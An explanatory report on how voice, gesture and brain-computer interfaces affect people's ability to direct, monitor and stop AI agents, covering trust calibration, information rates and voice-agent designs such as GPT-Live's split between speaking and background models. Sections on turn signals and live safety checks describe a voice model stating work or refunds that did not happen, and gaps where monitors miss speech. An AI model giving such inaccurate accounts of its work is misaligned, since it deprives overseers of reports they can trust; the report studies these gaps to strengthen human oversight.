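# Voice, gesture and brain-computer interfaces for AI systems, and how they affect human supervision

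## What are the new interfaces, and what does supervising an AI system require?

An interface is the means by which a person gives instructions to a machine and finds out what it is doing. For most of the history of personal computing, people have used a keyboard, a mouse or touchscreen, and a display, and they used the same equipment with AI chatbots. People can now also interact with AI systems through speech, small hand movements, and recordings of brain activity. Over the same years, many AI systems have become agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps (searching the web, filling in forms, running code, spending money) with little human input between steps. A chatbot user has an answer to judge, but someone who gives a task to an agent has to supervise it, and how well they can do that depends partly on the interface.

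Voice interfaces turn speech into something a language model can process, and turn the model's output back into speech. ChatGPT's original voice feature was a cascaded voice system, a chain of three models that transcribed speech, wrote a reply, and read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model that has powered the feature since July 2026. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder questions to a slower, more capable background model. Axios, in *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), reported that the company sees the release as a step towards making voice the main way people use AI. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described a desktop version that lets programmers press a hotkey while using another program and talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

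Gesture interfaces treat movements as commands. Some use cameras to follow the hand. Others use surface electromyography (sEMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. These rely on a decoder, a program that infers an intended word or movement from neural or muscle signals. A wristband picks up the signals that accompany a finger movement, and the decoder matches them to a command such as "select" or "scroll". The movement can be very small, and the wearer's hand can stay at their side. Meta sells such a wristband with its Ray-Ban Display glasses, which show text and images in one lens. A pinch or a swipe mostly picks among options already on display, so gesture interfaces usually need a screen, such as the one in these glasses.

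A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into output for a computer. Implanted BCIs serve people with severe paralysis. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) sorts them by where the electrodes sit: inside the brain tissue, on the brain's surface, or in a vein that drains it. People have used them to move cursors and robotic arms, to type, and to produce speech. One participant in Utrecht used hers at home without assistance for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years she had no other way to start a conversation. She gave it up seven and a half years after the operation, when control became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. Scalp BCIs avoid surgery by recording from outside the head, but the skull weakens the signal. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site summarising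 a Financial Times article, these devices are not yet sensitive enough to turn thoughts into reliable commands.

### How many people use them

Voice is widely used. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Quartz (2026) and other outlets repeated this figure, which is the company's own count. It includes people who use dictation, which types their speech into the message box. They still read the reply on the screen, so dictation changes how they give instructions but not how they check the result. The number of people who hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT is therefore smaller than 150 million, though OpenAI has not said by how much. The number who use their voice to direct an agent that acts for them is presumably smaller still.

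The best available figure for gesture interfaces is a loose upper limit. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes smart glasses with Meta, sold over seven million pairs in 2025, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* (2026). That total covers every model, but only the $800 Display glasses come with the muscle-sensing wristband. In February 2025, the company announced that it had sold two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses since their release in late 2023.

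Implanted BCIs are rare, but the number of recipients depends on what is counted. Peel, Bott and Cookson, writing for the Financial Times (2026), put it at fewer than 200 worldwide. That count seems to include temporary devices, since one recipient, Jasaun Knight, had his implant for only a few days, in a trial that ran alongside surgery for brain cancer. Yet a broad review cited by Xing and colleagues had already counted 214 patients, while a stricter one, limited to long-term clinical trials between 1998 and 2023, found 67. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) found 80 for motor impairment alone. In November 2026, Yicai (2026) reported an estimate by Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, that about 120 people in China had carried an implant for more than a month and still had it. The implant company Neuralink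 had another 21 participants in January, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which drew on the company's announcements. Those two groups total about 140, without the other American, European and Australian trials. It is safe to put the worldwide total in the low hundreds, but "fewer than 200" may already be out of date, particularly if it includes people who had an implant for only a few days.

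Implants have also begun to move beyond trials. In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, a system that helps people with paralysed hands to grasp. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in the world to win market approval. Yicai reports that surgeons had implanted twelve commercially by November. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of people who control a computer through sensors on the scalp.

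These numbers affect how strong the evidence is. Researchers can study voice in thousands of ordinary users, but all the evidence on control by implant comes from a small group of patients, most of whom work closely with the engineers who built their device.

### The four tasks of supervision

A person who supervises an AI system directs it, monitors it, intervenes when needed, and understands it well enough to do all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of human oversight centred on monitoring and intervention: a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. According to the paper, overseers can step in only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. If either is missing,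 a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

That definition leaves out directing because Gaube and colleagues write about high-risk work, such as reading brain scans, where a radiologist uses the AI tool and a senior colleague, appointed and trained for the purpose, audits the results. A person who talks to an agent on her phone does both jobs. She has not been trained to audit the agent's work and may not know that this is her job. Directing also belongs on the list because an instruction that goes wrong at the start can spoil everything after it, even if the agent carries it out faithfully.

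For example, a woman wants an agent to book a trip to Lisbon and pay for it with her card. She needs flights and three nights in a hotel near a conference, all for under 700 euros.

She does it first at a keyboard. Before she presses Enter, she notices that she has typed the 17th for her return, although the conference ends on the 18th, and corrects it, so the agent never receives the wrong date. The agent starts work and lists its steps on the screen, along with the flights and fares it has found. She answers email in another window, glancing over from time to time, and notices an arrival time of 23:50, which she had not thought to rule out. She clicks the stop button, adds an instruction to land before 20:00, and sets the agent going again. When the payment page appears, she reads the names, dates and total. She then looks for the fare conditions, because she has used this agent before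 and knows that it will sacrifice anything she hasn't specified to meet a price limit. The fare is non-refundable, so she tells the agent to find another.

This example includes all four tasks, and she found none of them difficult, in good part because of equipment that nobody designed for supervising AI agents. Typed text leaves a lasting record, so if the hotel charges the wrong amount a week later, she can scroll up and see whose mistake it was. Typing also gives her time to edit, since a draft has no effect until she sends it. A screen lets her skim, so she can jump to the price, skip the rest and come back to it. She can also notice something she never asked about, which is how she caught the late arrival. The stop control stays in view, so she does not have to remember a command or hope that the software recognises it.

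Text and screens supply all four of these advantages by default, though they don't always help. People click through payment pages without reading them, and a stop button depends on the software behind it to work. Designers of voice, gesture or neural interfaces have to add each advantage deliberately or do without it.

Now she runs the same errand by voice, through earbuds, while walking. She says "the fifteenth to the seventeenth, sorry, the eighteenth", and the software has to work out which date she means. The model that talks to her may not be the one that does the booking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that in voice agents developers build themselves, the live model carries on the conversation and delegates reasoning and actions to whatever models and tools the developer has paired with it. After a minute she hears that there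 is a flight for 212 euros and a hotel ten minutes from the venue, and the voice asks whether to go ahead.

That summary leaves out the arrival time and the refund terms. She could ask for them, but she would have to think of them first, whereas at the keyboard she simply saw them. If she says "stop", she might mean that the voice should stop talking or that the agent should stop booking, and if the voice goes silent, she can't tell whether the background model has stopped too. Afterwards she may find a transcript in the app, but it records only what she and the voice said, not what the agent did.

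Speaking also saves her from waiting until she gets home to a keyboard. She can interrupt with "why that hotel?" as soon as the question occurs to her, and she may explain more of what she wants aloud than she would bother to type. For a person who cannot use a keyboard at all, a spoken or neural channel may be the only way to supervise the system.

Real products also mix the channels. GPT-Live can show visual cards on subjects such as weather, stocks and sports while a user talks, though it did not support screen sharing or video at its launch in July. A programmer who talks to Codex from a desktop can see the code, so she gives directions by voice and monitors by eye. Atty Eleti, OpenAI's voice product lead, said he had held 30- to 40-minute conversations with the new voice mode during walks, Quartz reported. Although the software is much the same in both cases, voice with a screen in view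 and voice without one are close to being different interfaces for supervision.

### Over-trust, over-reliance and calibrated trust

How carefully the traveller checks the booking depends in part on how much she trusts the agent. Over-trust means believing a system is more reliable than it is, as she does if she wrongly believes that the agent always looks at refund terms. Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. She over-relies on the agent if she approves a fare on the wrong date, even if she doesn't believe the agent is reliable.

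The standard treatment of trust is John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which reviews decades of research on automated machinery. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, rather than exceeding it (over-trust) or falling short of it (distrust). Distrust can waste effort, since a person who checks everything twice may save no work by delegating the task.

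A hypothetical example shows why calibration matters. Suppose a wrong booking costs her 400 euros. If the agent gets one booking in twenty wrong, the expected loss is 20 euros a trip, and spending two minutes checking the payment page is worthwhile if it catches the mistake. If the agent gets one in 10,000 wrong, the expected loss is four cents, and the check is hardly worth two minutes. She therefore needs to know roughly how often the agent fails to decide whether to check.

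A supervisor also needs to trust the system more for some tasks than for others. The traveller, for example, may be right to let the agent search for fares but wrong to let it handle the small print. Lee and See describe two further properties of trust that matter here: resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do, and specificity, which is how far that trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system as a whole.

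Trust influences how much people rely on an AI agent but doesn't fully determine it. Someone who distrusts an agent may still say "yes, go ahead" because she is crossing a road and would have to get out her phone to check. Someone who trusts it far too much may still read every line because her employer requires a receipt. It therefore matters whether an experiment measures belief, with a questionnaire about trust, or behaviour, by counting the wrong answers that people accepted. A new interface could change one without changing the other, and supervision ultimately depends on behaviour. Gaube and colleagues argue that the most demanding form of oversight requires appropriate reliance, in which people override the system's errors and leave its correct outputs alone.

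The interface also affects how people correct their trust over time, because they lower it when they find mistakes. The traveller saw the 23:50 arrival when she was at the keyboard, and learned something about how this agent chooses flights. She might learn it at the airport if she booked on foot, or never if the late flight suited her. In that case she would count the booking as a success and check the next one a little less.

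## How much can a person tell a machine, and learn from it, through each channel?

The traveller sends instructions and receives fares, times and conditions, and the two directions can run at very different speeds. The simplest measure of speed is words a minute, which works for typing, speech, reading and listening. It doesn't apply to a mouse click, a pinch or a brain signal, so researchers also measure channels in bits a second, which puts a click and a sentence on the same rough scale.

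### Words a minute

Most people speak faster than they type. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people take in information and act on it. The recommended pace for narrating a presentation is 160 words a minute. The gap is wider for most people, because few are advanced typists.

When the machine is communicating to the person, text is usually faster than speech. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Audiobook narrators read at 140 to 180. Speaking to a machine therefore saves time, but listening to its answer usually takes longer than reading it. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* (Pike, 2026)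 concludes that people should speak to AI systems and the systems should answer on a screen.

A faster voice removes some of the listener's disadvantage. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read some texts and listen to matched ones at various speeds. Comprehension held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315. The participants' natural reading speed was 269, so they could follow speech as fast as they read. Dense material may need a slower voice, though. Brysbaert cites an experiment in which any increase in speed reduced comprehension of a formal lecture, and another study that recommends 170 words a minute for dense radio news. A report on fares and refund terms is probably closer to the lecture.

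### Bits a second

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. A word carries more information the less predictable it is, and a word with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits.

Zheng and Meister apply this to their typist. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist writes two words a second, at five characters a word, and so produces 10 bits a second. That is equivalent to picking one of about a thousand equally likely options every second. The same conversion gives 13 bits a second for narration at 160 words a minute.

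Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second. They compared 17 languages that differ greatly in how much information a syllable holds, and found that the rates were similar because languages with less informative syllables tend to be spoken faster.

Context explains most of the gap between 39 and 13 bits a second. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but someone who has just heard that fish is healthy half expects it, so it carries less information. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given roughly the preceding half-minute of talk. They found that speech carried about 4 bits a word, or 13 bits a second, and that over a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.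 The 13 bits are an average over a few seconds of ordinary talk, so some seconds carry far more, and the figure depends on how well the model predicts conversation.

The lower figure is the better guide to how much a person tells an agent, provided the agent shares the context. For example, "Same hotel as last time" is a complete instruction if the agent has a record of the last trip. Otherwise, the traveller has to give the name, the city and perhaps the type of room.

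Pointing devices have their own measure, which assigns more bits to hitting a small or distant target than a large, near one. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) found that people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with the Brainfingers headset. This result is for one non-surgical device and provides little evidence about implants. Zheng and Meister estimated that a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting conveyed 1.5 bits a second.

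A gesture interface that recognises only eight movements carries at most three bits per movement, however nimble the wearer, because its vocabulary is so small. Hands can convey much more than this. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, observes that sign languages seem to convey meaning about as fast as speech, at around two signs a second.

The table lists these rates. The bit rates for reading and listening are based on Zheng and Meister's figure of five bits a word, and the conversational speed is calculated from Bergey and DeDeo's two averages.

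| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing (advanced typist) | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking (narration) | 160 | 13 |
| Speaking (conversation, without interruptions) | about 196 | 13 |
| Silent reading (non-fiction) | 238 | about 20 |
| Listening (audiobook) | 140–180 | 12–15 |
| Pointing with a mouse | – | 4.8–6.4 |
| Pointing with the Brainfingers headset | – | 0.3–0.5 |

### Is 10 bits a second a limit?

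Zheng and Meister argue that the brain, rather than the fingers or mouth, limits how fast people can communicate. Their most striking evidence comes from competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it in about seven. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. If his hands had limited his speed, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it. Memory contests, video games and laboratory tests give similar rates, mostly between 5 and 18 bits a second. They predict that even a person with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already handle.

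The paper's figure of about 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude, since a few of its own entries are well above that. It puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, which would mean 336 to 540 words a minute at five bits a word. That is probably too high, because Brysbaert's average reading speed implies about 20 bits a second. The entry for speech is Coupé's 39 bits a second, which leaves out most of the context.

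Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told *The New York Times* that the case for conscious tasks was "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). He objected that the estimate ignores what the nervous system does unconsciously, such as keeping a person upright while she walks. He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). They may well be right about the brain as a whole, but approving a payment is a conscious task, so the objection matters less when the estimate is used as a guide to supervision.

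In *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, Paradromics objects that the argument against high-capacity implants depends on the 10 bits capturing everything. The company develops such implants and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the estimates for typing and narration do count only words. Pike points out that "okay" can mean anything from enthusiastic agreement to "get out of my office", depending on how someone says it, and a transcript doesn't record the difference.

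Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the hands or mouth. Whether one exists is an open empirical question. Jiang nevertheless expects diminishing returns from extra electrodes, because the signals a device can record, the content a decoder can extract from them and the message a person endorses are three different quantities. A decoder might pick up a word that the user considered and then dropped, so the user has to select and confirm a word before it counts as an instruction. More electrodes don't necessarily reduce the time this takes.

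### What is an unreliable "yes" worth?

Confirmation itself may pass through a noisy channel. BCI researchers have a formula for the information in one selection, which takes errors into account:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

*N* is the number of options and *P* is the probability that the decoder picks the one the user intended. The first term is the information a perfect selection would carry. The other two terms are zero or negative and subtract the uncertainty caused by errors. Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the information transfer rate. The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want each option and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Implant researchers don't often use this rate. Of the 112 studies in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*,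 83 reported some measure of accuracy and only nine reported a transfer rate.

Suppose the agent asks whether to pay, and a headset reads the traveller's answer as yes or no with 90% accuracy. Then N = 2 and P = 0.9, and

B = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53 bit.

A yes-or-no answer read with 90% accuracy loses almost half its information, because the agent can't tell which tenth of the answers are wrong. At 99% accuracy the answer carries 0.92 bit, and at 50% it carries nothing, like a coin toss. Larger menus lose a smaller share: with 36 keys and the same 90% accuracy, each selection still carries 4.2 of a possible 5.2 bits. A person typing can also see a wrong letter and delete it, whereas an agent that receives a wrong "yes" may have bought the ticket before the person can correct it.

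The formula also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they aren't when the task is approving requests. If the traveller answers 1,000 payment requests and wants to refuse 50, then at 90% accuracy about five of her refusals will register as approvals, and about 95 of her approvals will register as refusals. The mistaken refusals are a nuisance, but any of the mistaken approvals could cost her 400 euros.

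The agent could ask twice and pay only after two yeses. If the errors are independent, one refusal in 100 is misread as approval, so the expected number of unwanted payments falls from five to 0.5. The number of blocked approvals rises from 95 to about 180. Asking twice nearly halves the information carried per reading, but it is probably still better for supervision. How much better depends on whether the errors are independent, which is doubtful. If the signal has drifted or the user is tired, the second reading may well repeat the first mistake.

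### Listening to a long log

Before she approves anything, the traveller has to find out what the agent did. Suppose its log runs to 3,000 words. She can read it in 12.6 minutes at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, while listening to it at 150 words a minute takes 20 minutes. Both may take longer in practice, because real logs are full of prices, file names and error messages.

Faster playback could in theory close that gap, since at 270 words a minute the recording would last 11 minutes. But she still couldn't skim it. Carver, a reading researcher whose older estimates Brysbaert reviews, put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650, so a reader could skim a 3,000-word log in 6.7 minutes or scan it in 4.6. Brysbaert doubts that readers have as many separate "gears" as Carver thought, but accepts the distinction between reading and scanning.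 A listener who wants to hear about every payment has to listen to the whole log, unless the software can find the payments for her.

Long spoken passages also burden memory more than the same content in writing, because listeners must remember the earlier parts while taking in the later ones. Educational psychologists call this the transient information effect. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* notes that each speech sound is gone once the speaker has made it, so listeners have to make sense of speech as they hear it.

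Checking an agent's work often requires remembering earlier details. A traveller listening to a log might hear in the second minute that the fare excludes baggage, and in the fifteenth that the total is 690 euros. She will notice that a suitcase takes her over the 700-euro limit only if she still remembers the first point. If the log were written, she could look back. Research on this effect comes mainly from teaching rather than from people auditing software, so it doesn't measure how many errors a listener would miss. It suggests that a two-sentence update is a much safer use of voice than a full log.

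People in conversation adjust to one another's limits. Listeners in Bergey and DeDeo's recordings said something like "yeah" or "mhm" every 23 seconds on average. They usually did so after the speaker's words had become more predictable, and what the speaker said next tended to be more surprising. A voice reading out a log at a fixed pace doesn't adjust to the listener in this way.

### Short commands and long checks

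Delegating to an agent is appealing mostly because a short command can produce a long result. A few words are enough because, as Jiang says of human conversation, they draw on knowledge that both sides already have. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robotic aid "Siri: sip beer" and leaving the movements to the machine. As agents get better at filling in the details, each word of instruction can produce more work, and people have more to check.

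If the traveller's instruction is 25 words long, it takes her 30 seconds to type at 50 words a minute, or 10 seconds to speak at 150. Including the time to read the log, the whole job takes 13.1 minutes if she types the command and 12.8 if she speaks it. A brain implant that delivered the command instantly would cut the total to 12.6 minutes, less than 4% below typing. If she speaks the command and then listens to the log at 150 words a minute, the job takes 20.2 minutes, about seven minutes longer than typing and reading.

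A faster way of saying yes doesn't help much either. At five bits a word, the log holds about 15,000 bits, and her approval adds at most one. Her approval is useful as a safeguard only if she has taken in enough of the log to know whether to give it. She also can't make up the time by running more agents, because five agents that each produce such a log every hour would give her 63 minutes of reading an hour. If she listened to the logs at 150 words a minute instead, three agents would fill the hour.

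Fast input can indirectly help a person check an agent's work. If she gives fuller instructions by voice, she may have fewer mistakes to find later. She can also ask "Did you book anything non-refundable?" in about three seconds, and a correct answer could save her from reading most of the log. But if the agent itself answers, she is relying on the system she meant to check.

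## What happens behind a live voice conversation?

When the traveller asks aloud whether the agent booked anything non-refundable, the model that answers may have a lot of information about the booking or very little, depending on which of three designs the voice system uses. To compare the designs, suppose she says, "Find me a refundable flight to Lisbon, out on the fifteenth and back on the seventeenth, sorry, the eighteenth, and book it."

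### The cascaded system

A cascaded voice system first has to work out when the traveller has finished speaking. Most commercial voice systems use a voice activity detector, a small program that ends the speaker's turn after a set length of silence. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers newer models that use the same kind of detector, gives a default wait of about 800 milliseconds. A wait of 100 or 200 milliseconds would cut sentences in half at natural pauses, and one of two seconds or more would make the system feel slow. If the traveller pauses for a second after "seventeenth" to check her calendar, the default setting ends her turn. The system then receives the wrong date as a complete instruction and her correction as a second message.

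Next, a speech-to-text model transcribes what she said. A language model reads the transcript, calls the airline's search and booking tools, and writes a reply, which a third model converts to speech. The words she hears therefore come from the model that made the booking, which has the airline's responses in its context (the material it can draw on when it writes).

This design leaves a good record, because the transcript is the same text that the language model acted on. If it reads "seventeenth", the mistake happened before the text reached the language model. If it reads "eighteenth" and the ticket is for the 17th, the mistake happened in the language model or the booking tool. The design also has drawbacks. OpenAI says that with the first ChatGPT voice feature, replies were slow and information could be lost between one model and the next. If the traveller says "book it" with obvious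 doubt in her voice, the language model receives only the words.

### The speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model doesn't need a text stage. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which GPT-Live replaced as the default, used one model to both take in and produce audio, so a doubtful tone in "book it" could at least reach the model that composed the reply. It still worked in turns, and a pause or background noise could end a turn too soon.

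OpenAI's Realtime service lets developers build voice agents on this design, and the model that speaks also chooses which tools to use. In OpenAI's example, the model chooses between checking availability and booking an appointment, and the developer's software runs the chosen function and returns the result. The traveller therefore hears the same model that decided to book, and that model has the booking result in its context.

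The transcript is weaker evidence here than in a cascade, because the model didn't act on it. Google's audio models reply only in audio, and a developer who wants text has to switch on transcription for each side of the conversation. If the transcript has the right date and the ticket has the wrong one, the model may have misheard the traveller, or it may have heard her correctly and made a mistake later. The tool call is more useful because it contains the date the model requested, but it is usually in the developer's logs, where the traveller can't see it.

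Tool calls used to interrupt the conversation. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live waited for the tool's result before starting its reply. Gemini 3.8 Live makes tool calls in the background by default, so it can discuss hotels with the traveller while the airline search runs. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* uses a search of live flight prices as an example of such a call. A second version, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, also reasons in the background, at a depth the developer sets. Google's guide doesn't say whether a separate model does this reasoning, but developers can request summaries of it, which add to the record.

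### A speaking model and an acting model

The newest design combines a full-duplex model with a background model. The AI company Thinking Machines describes its version in *Interaction Models*. The full-duplex model works in slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice, it takes in that much sound (and video, if there is any) and generates that much output, which is mostly silence while the user is talking. "Sorry, the eighteenth" takes about a second to say, or five slices. No detector has to decide when the traveller has finished, so the wrong date isn't automatically sent if they pause after "seventeenth".

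The company's model has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 12 billion of them at a time, which helps it run fast enough to keep up this pace. When a task needs more thought, the model sends it to the background model along with the full conversation so far, then keeps talking to the user and works the results in as they arrive.

GPT-Live divides the work in a similar way. When it launched in ChatGPT, the background model was GPT-5.5. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the two models share the context of the conversation but run separately. In the version for developers, GPT-Live decides when to delegate, but OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application.

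Developers can let OpenAI run the background model, in which case GPT-Live supplies it with the conversation context. They can also connect their own agent, which OpenAI calls client delegation. GPT-Live's request then contains an identifier and a time but no description of the task, so the application has to work out what the user wants from the transcript. OpenAI suggests warning the background model that transcripts can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections. Client delegation brings back part of the old cascade, because an agent that relies on the transcript gets only the words of the traveller's hesitant "book it", while GPT-Live receives the sound.

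Information is also lost on the way back. Under client delegation, the application sends GPT-Live updates about the background work, each up to 500 tokens long, or perhaps 375 English words. OpenAI has trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the updates it is meant to say aloud. Other updates give it facts to use later if they become relevant. A 3,000-word log would fill about eight updates, but OpenAI advises developers to keep long records and full tool output in the background and send only the relevant facts, which the traveller then hears in paraphrase.

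If the summary left out the refund terms, GPT-Live should pass her question to the background model. The template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells it to do this before giving any answer that depends on background work, and not to guess the result while waiting. Language models usually follow such instructions, but they aren't guaranteed to.

GPT-Live can also lose details from earlier in a long conversation. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that the model's context holds 128,000 tokens. Once the context is more than 90% full, the system starts a replacement "voice engine" within the same session. The replacement gets the developer's original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, some of it summarized. The voice stays the same, because a developer can change it only by starting a new session. If the traveller said an hour ago that she wouldn't accept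 a late arrival, the replacement may have that only in summary, or not at all. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers to store important facts and confirmed actions in their own application.

GPT-Live sends the application a transcript in fragments with approximate times. A developer can also store a recording, with the user on one channel and the model on the other, but storage is off by default and recordings are available for 30 days. The application has to log the background model's work separately.

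| Design | Model the traveller hears | Model that chooses the actions | What the speaking model has about the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | A text-to-speech model | The language model that wrote the reply | Only the text of the reply | The text the language model read and wrote, and its tool calls |
| Speech-to-speech | The single audio model | The same model | The tool results | Optional transcripts, and the tool calls |
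| GPT-Live with client delegation | GPT-Live | The developer's chosen agent | Short updates from the application | Transcript fragments, an optional recording, and whatever the application logs |

### Why the end of a turn need not be the end of a task

If a model can't reply until its tools have finished, the end of its spoken answer is a fairly good sign that the work is over. That sign is unreliable when tools run in the background, because the model can finish speaking before they are done. For example, its turn might end after "I'm looking for refundable fares now," when the search has only just begun.

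Google's guide warns developers that when Extended Thinking is reasoning in the background, a message marked "turnComplete: true" doesn't mean the session is idle. Developers have to check a separate field, "interaction_status", which is either "IN_PROGRESS" or "IDLE". But several of the guide's own code samples, written for the standard model, collect messages until "turnComplete" arrives and then close the session. A developer who copied them for Extended Thinking could close the session while the model was still working. An app that used the same signal to display "done" would mislead the traveller.

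GPT-Live's transcript has no end-of-turn signal, but what the user hears may still not match the work being done in the background. OpenAI cautions that when the voice says "I'm checking that", this doesn't confirm that any background work has started. A finished background task also doesn't mean that the user has heard the result, since the spoken answer may have been cut off. The traveller could therefore wait for a search that never began, or have a ticket without knowing it. If she talks over the voice, the background work continues.

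OpenAI advises developers to run separate checks on the booking record and on the audio that the user's device played. It also tells them to announce a booking only after the booking service has confirmed it. Someone who has only earbuds can't make either check herself, so she depends on the developer having followed this advice.

### Safety checks that run during speech

When a conversation has no separate turns, safety software also has no natural point at which to review a reply. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation.

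The card doesn't report how quickly these checks act, how much unsafe speech they miss, or how often they interrupt harmless speech. Its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, provides no evidence about the checks because the testers worked with the system-level safeguards switched off. That was a sensible way to test the model's own training.

The card does report safety scores for the model's responses. On difficult prompts taken from real users' audio, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour, against 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode, and 0.96 for self-harm, against 0.89. OpenAI built this test around cases that the older models had handled poorly, so almost any successor would look better. The categories all concern harmful content. The card reports no test of whether GPT-Live accurately describes the background model's work, which is what the traveller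 most needs to know.

Checks need to be fast because nobody can take back a spoken sentence. At 150 words a minute, "Your refund has gone through" takes two seconds to say. If a check takes two seconds to find that no refund exists, the caller has already heard the false statement. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, which explains how developers can add their own checks, says that a correction can't retract audio the caller has heard. A developer can hold back each stretch of speech until it passes a check, but this adds a delay, and avoiding delays was much of the reason for building a full-duplex model. Speech that the application discards also stays in the model's context, so GPT-Live may continue as though the caller had heard it.

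Actions are easier to control than speech. OpenAI recommends that developers block any action that needs approval until its check has passed, and keep it blocked if the check fails or times out. A payment can wait two seconds without disrupting the conversation, so a check that is too slow to stop a false sentence from being spoken may still be fast enough to stop a bad payment.

### Does live conversation let more human judgement through?

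Thinking Machines presents real-time interaction as a way to keep people involved in AI work. It argues that people can rarely specify everything they want at the start, so good results depend on someone clarifying and correcting as the work goes on. AI companies have concentrated on autonomy instead, and people get pushed out because "the interface has no room for them". A turn-based model takes in nothing new while generating a reply, and it can't perceive what the user is doing until she finishes typing or speaking. The company says this limits how much of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement reaches the model, and how much of the model's work the person can understand. It compares this to resolving a crucial disagreement by email rather than in person.

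Thinking Machines draws on research by Clark and Brennan, who found that communication improves when people can interact with the same things, receive information as the other person produces it, and speak and listen at the same time. A voice in the traveller's earbuds can offer the last two but not the first, because she doesn't see the fares. Thinking Machines' model can take in video and show the user things, so the argument is stronger for that system than for voice alone.

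The published tests support a narrower claim, that the model is easier to talk to. It took 0.40 seconds to respond when its turn came, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest rival tested. It also scored 77.8 on a test of how well models handle interruptions and background speech, where the best rival scored 54.3. That test plays recorded audio to the model, with no live user. To show that live interaction lets people contribute more of their judgement, someone would have to compare how many mistakes people catch, or how good the finished work is, with and without it.

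The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, objects that a model fast enough to work in 200-millisecond slices "cannot be particularly intelligent". Thinking Machines' own results partly support him. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the model answered 75.7% correctly by itself and 96.5% with the background model's help, which is about seven times as many errors without help. The company also says its larger models are currently too slow for live use. Goedecke suspects that adding a strong background model was partly an easy way to get competitive scores, though he accepts that any live model needs somewhere to send hard problems.

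On BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find facts, GPT-Live answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that the largest gains came on the kind of task that GPT-Live passes to GPT-5.5. Those gains are weak evidence of how capable the voice model is when it answers by itself.

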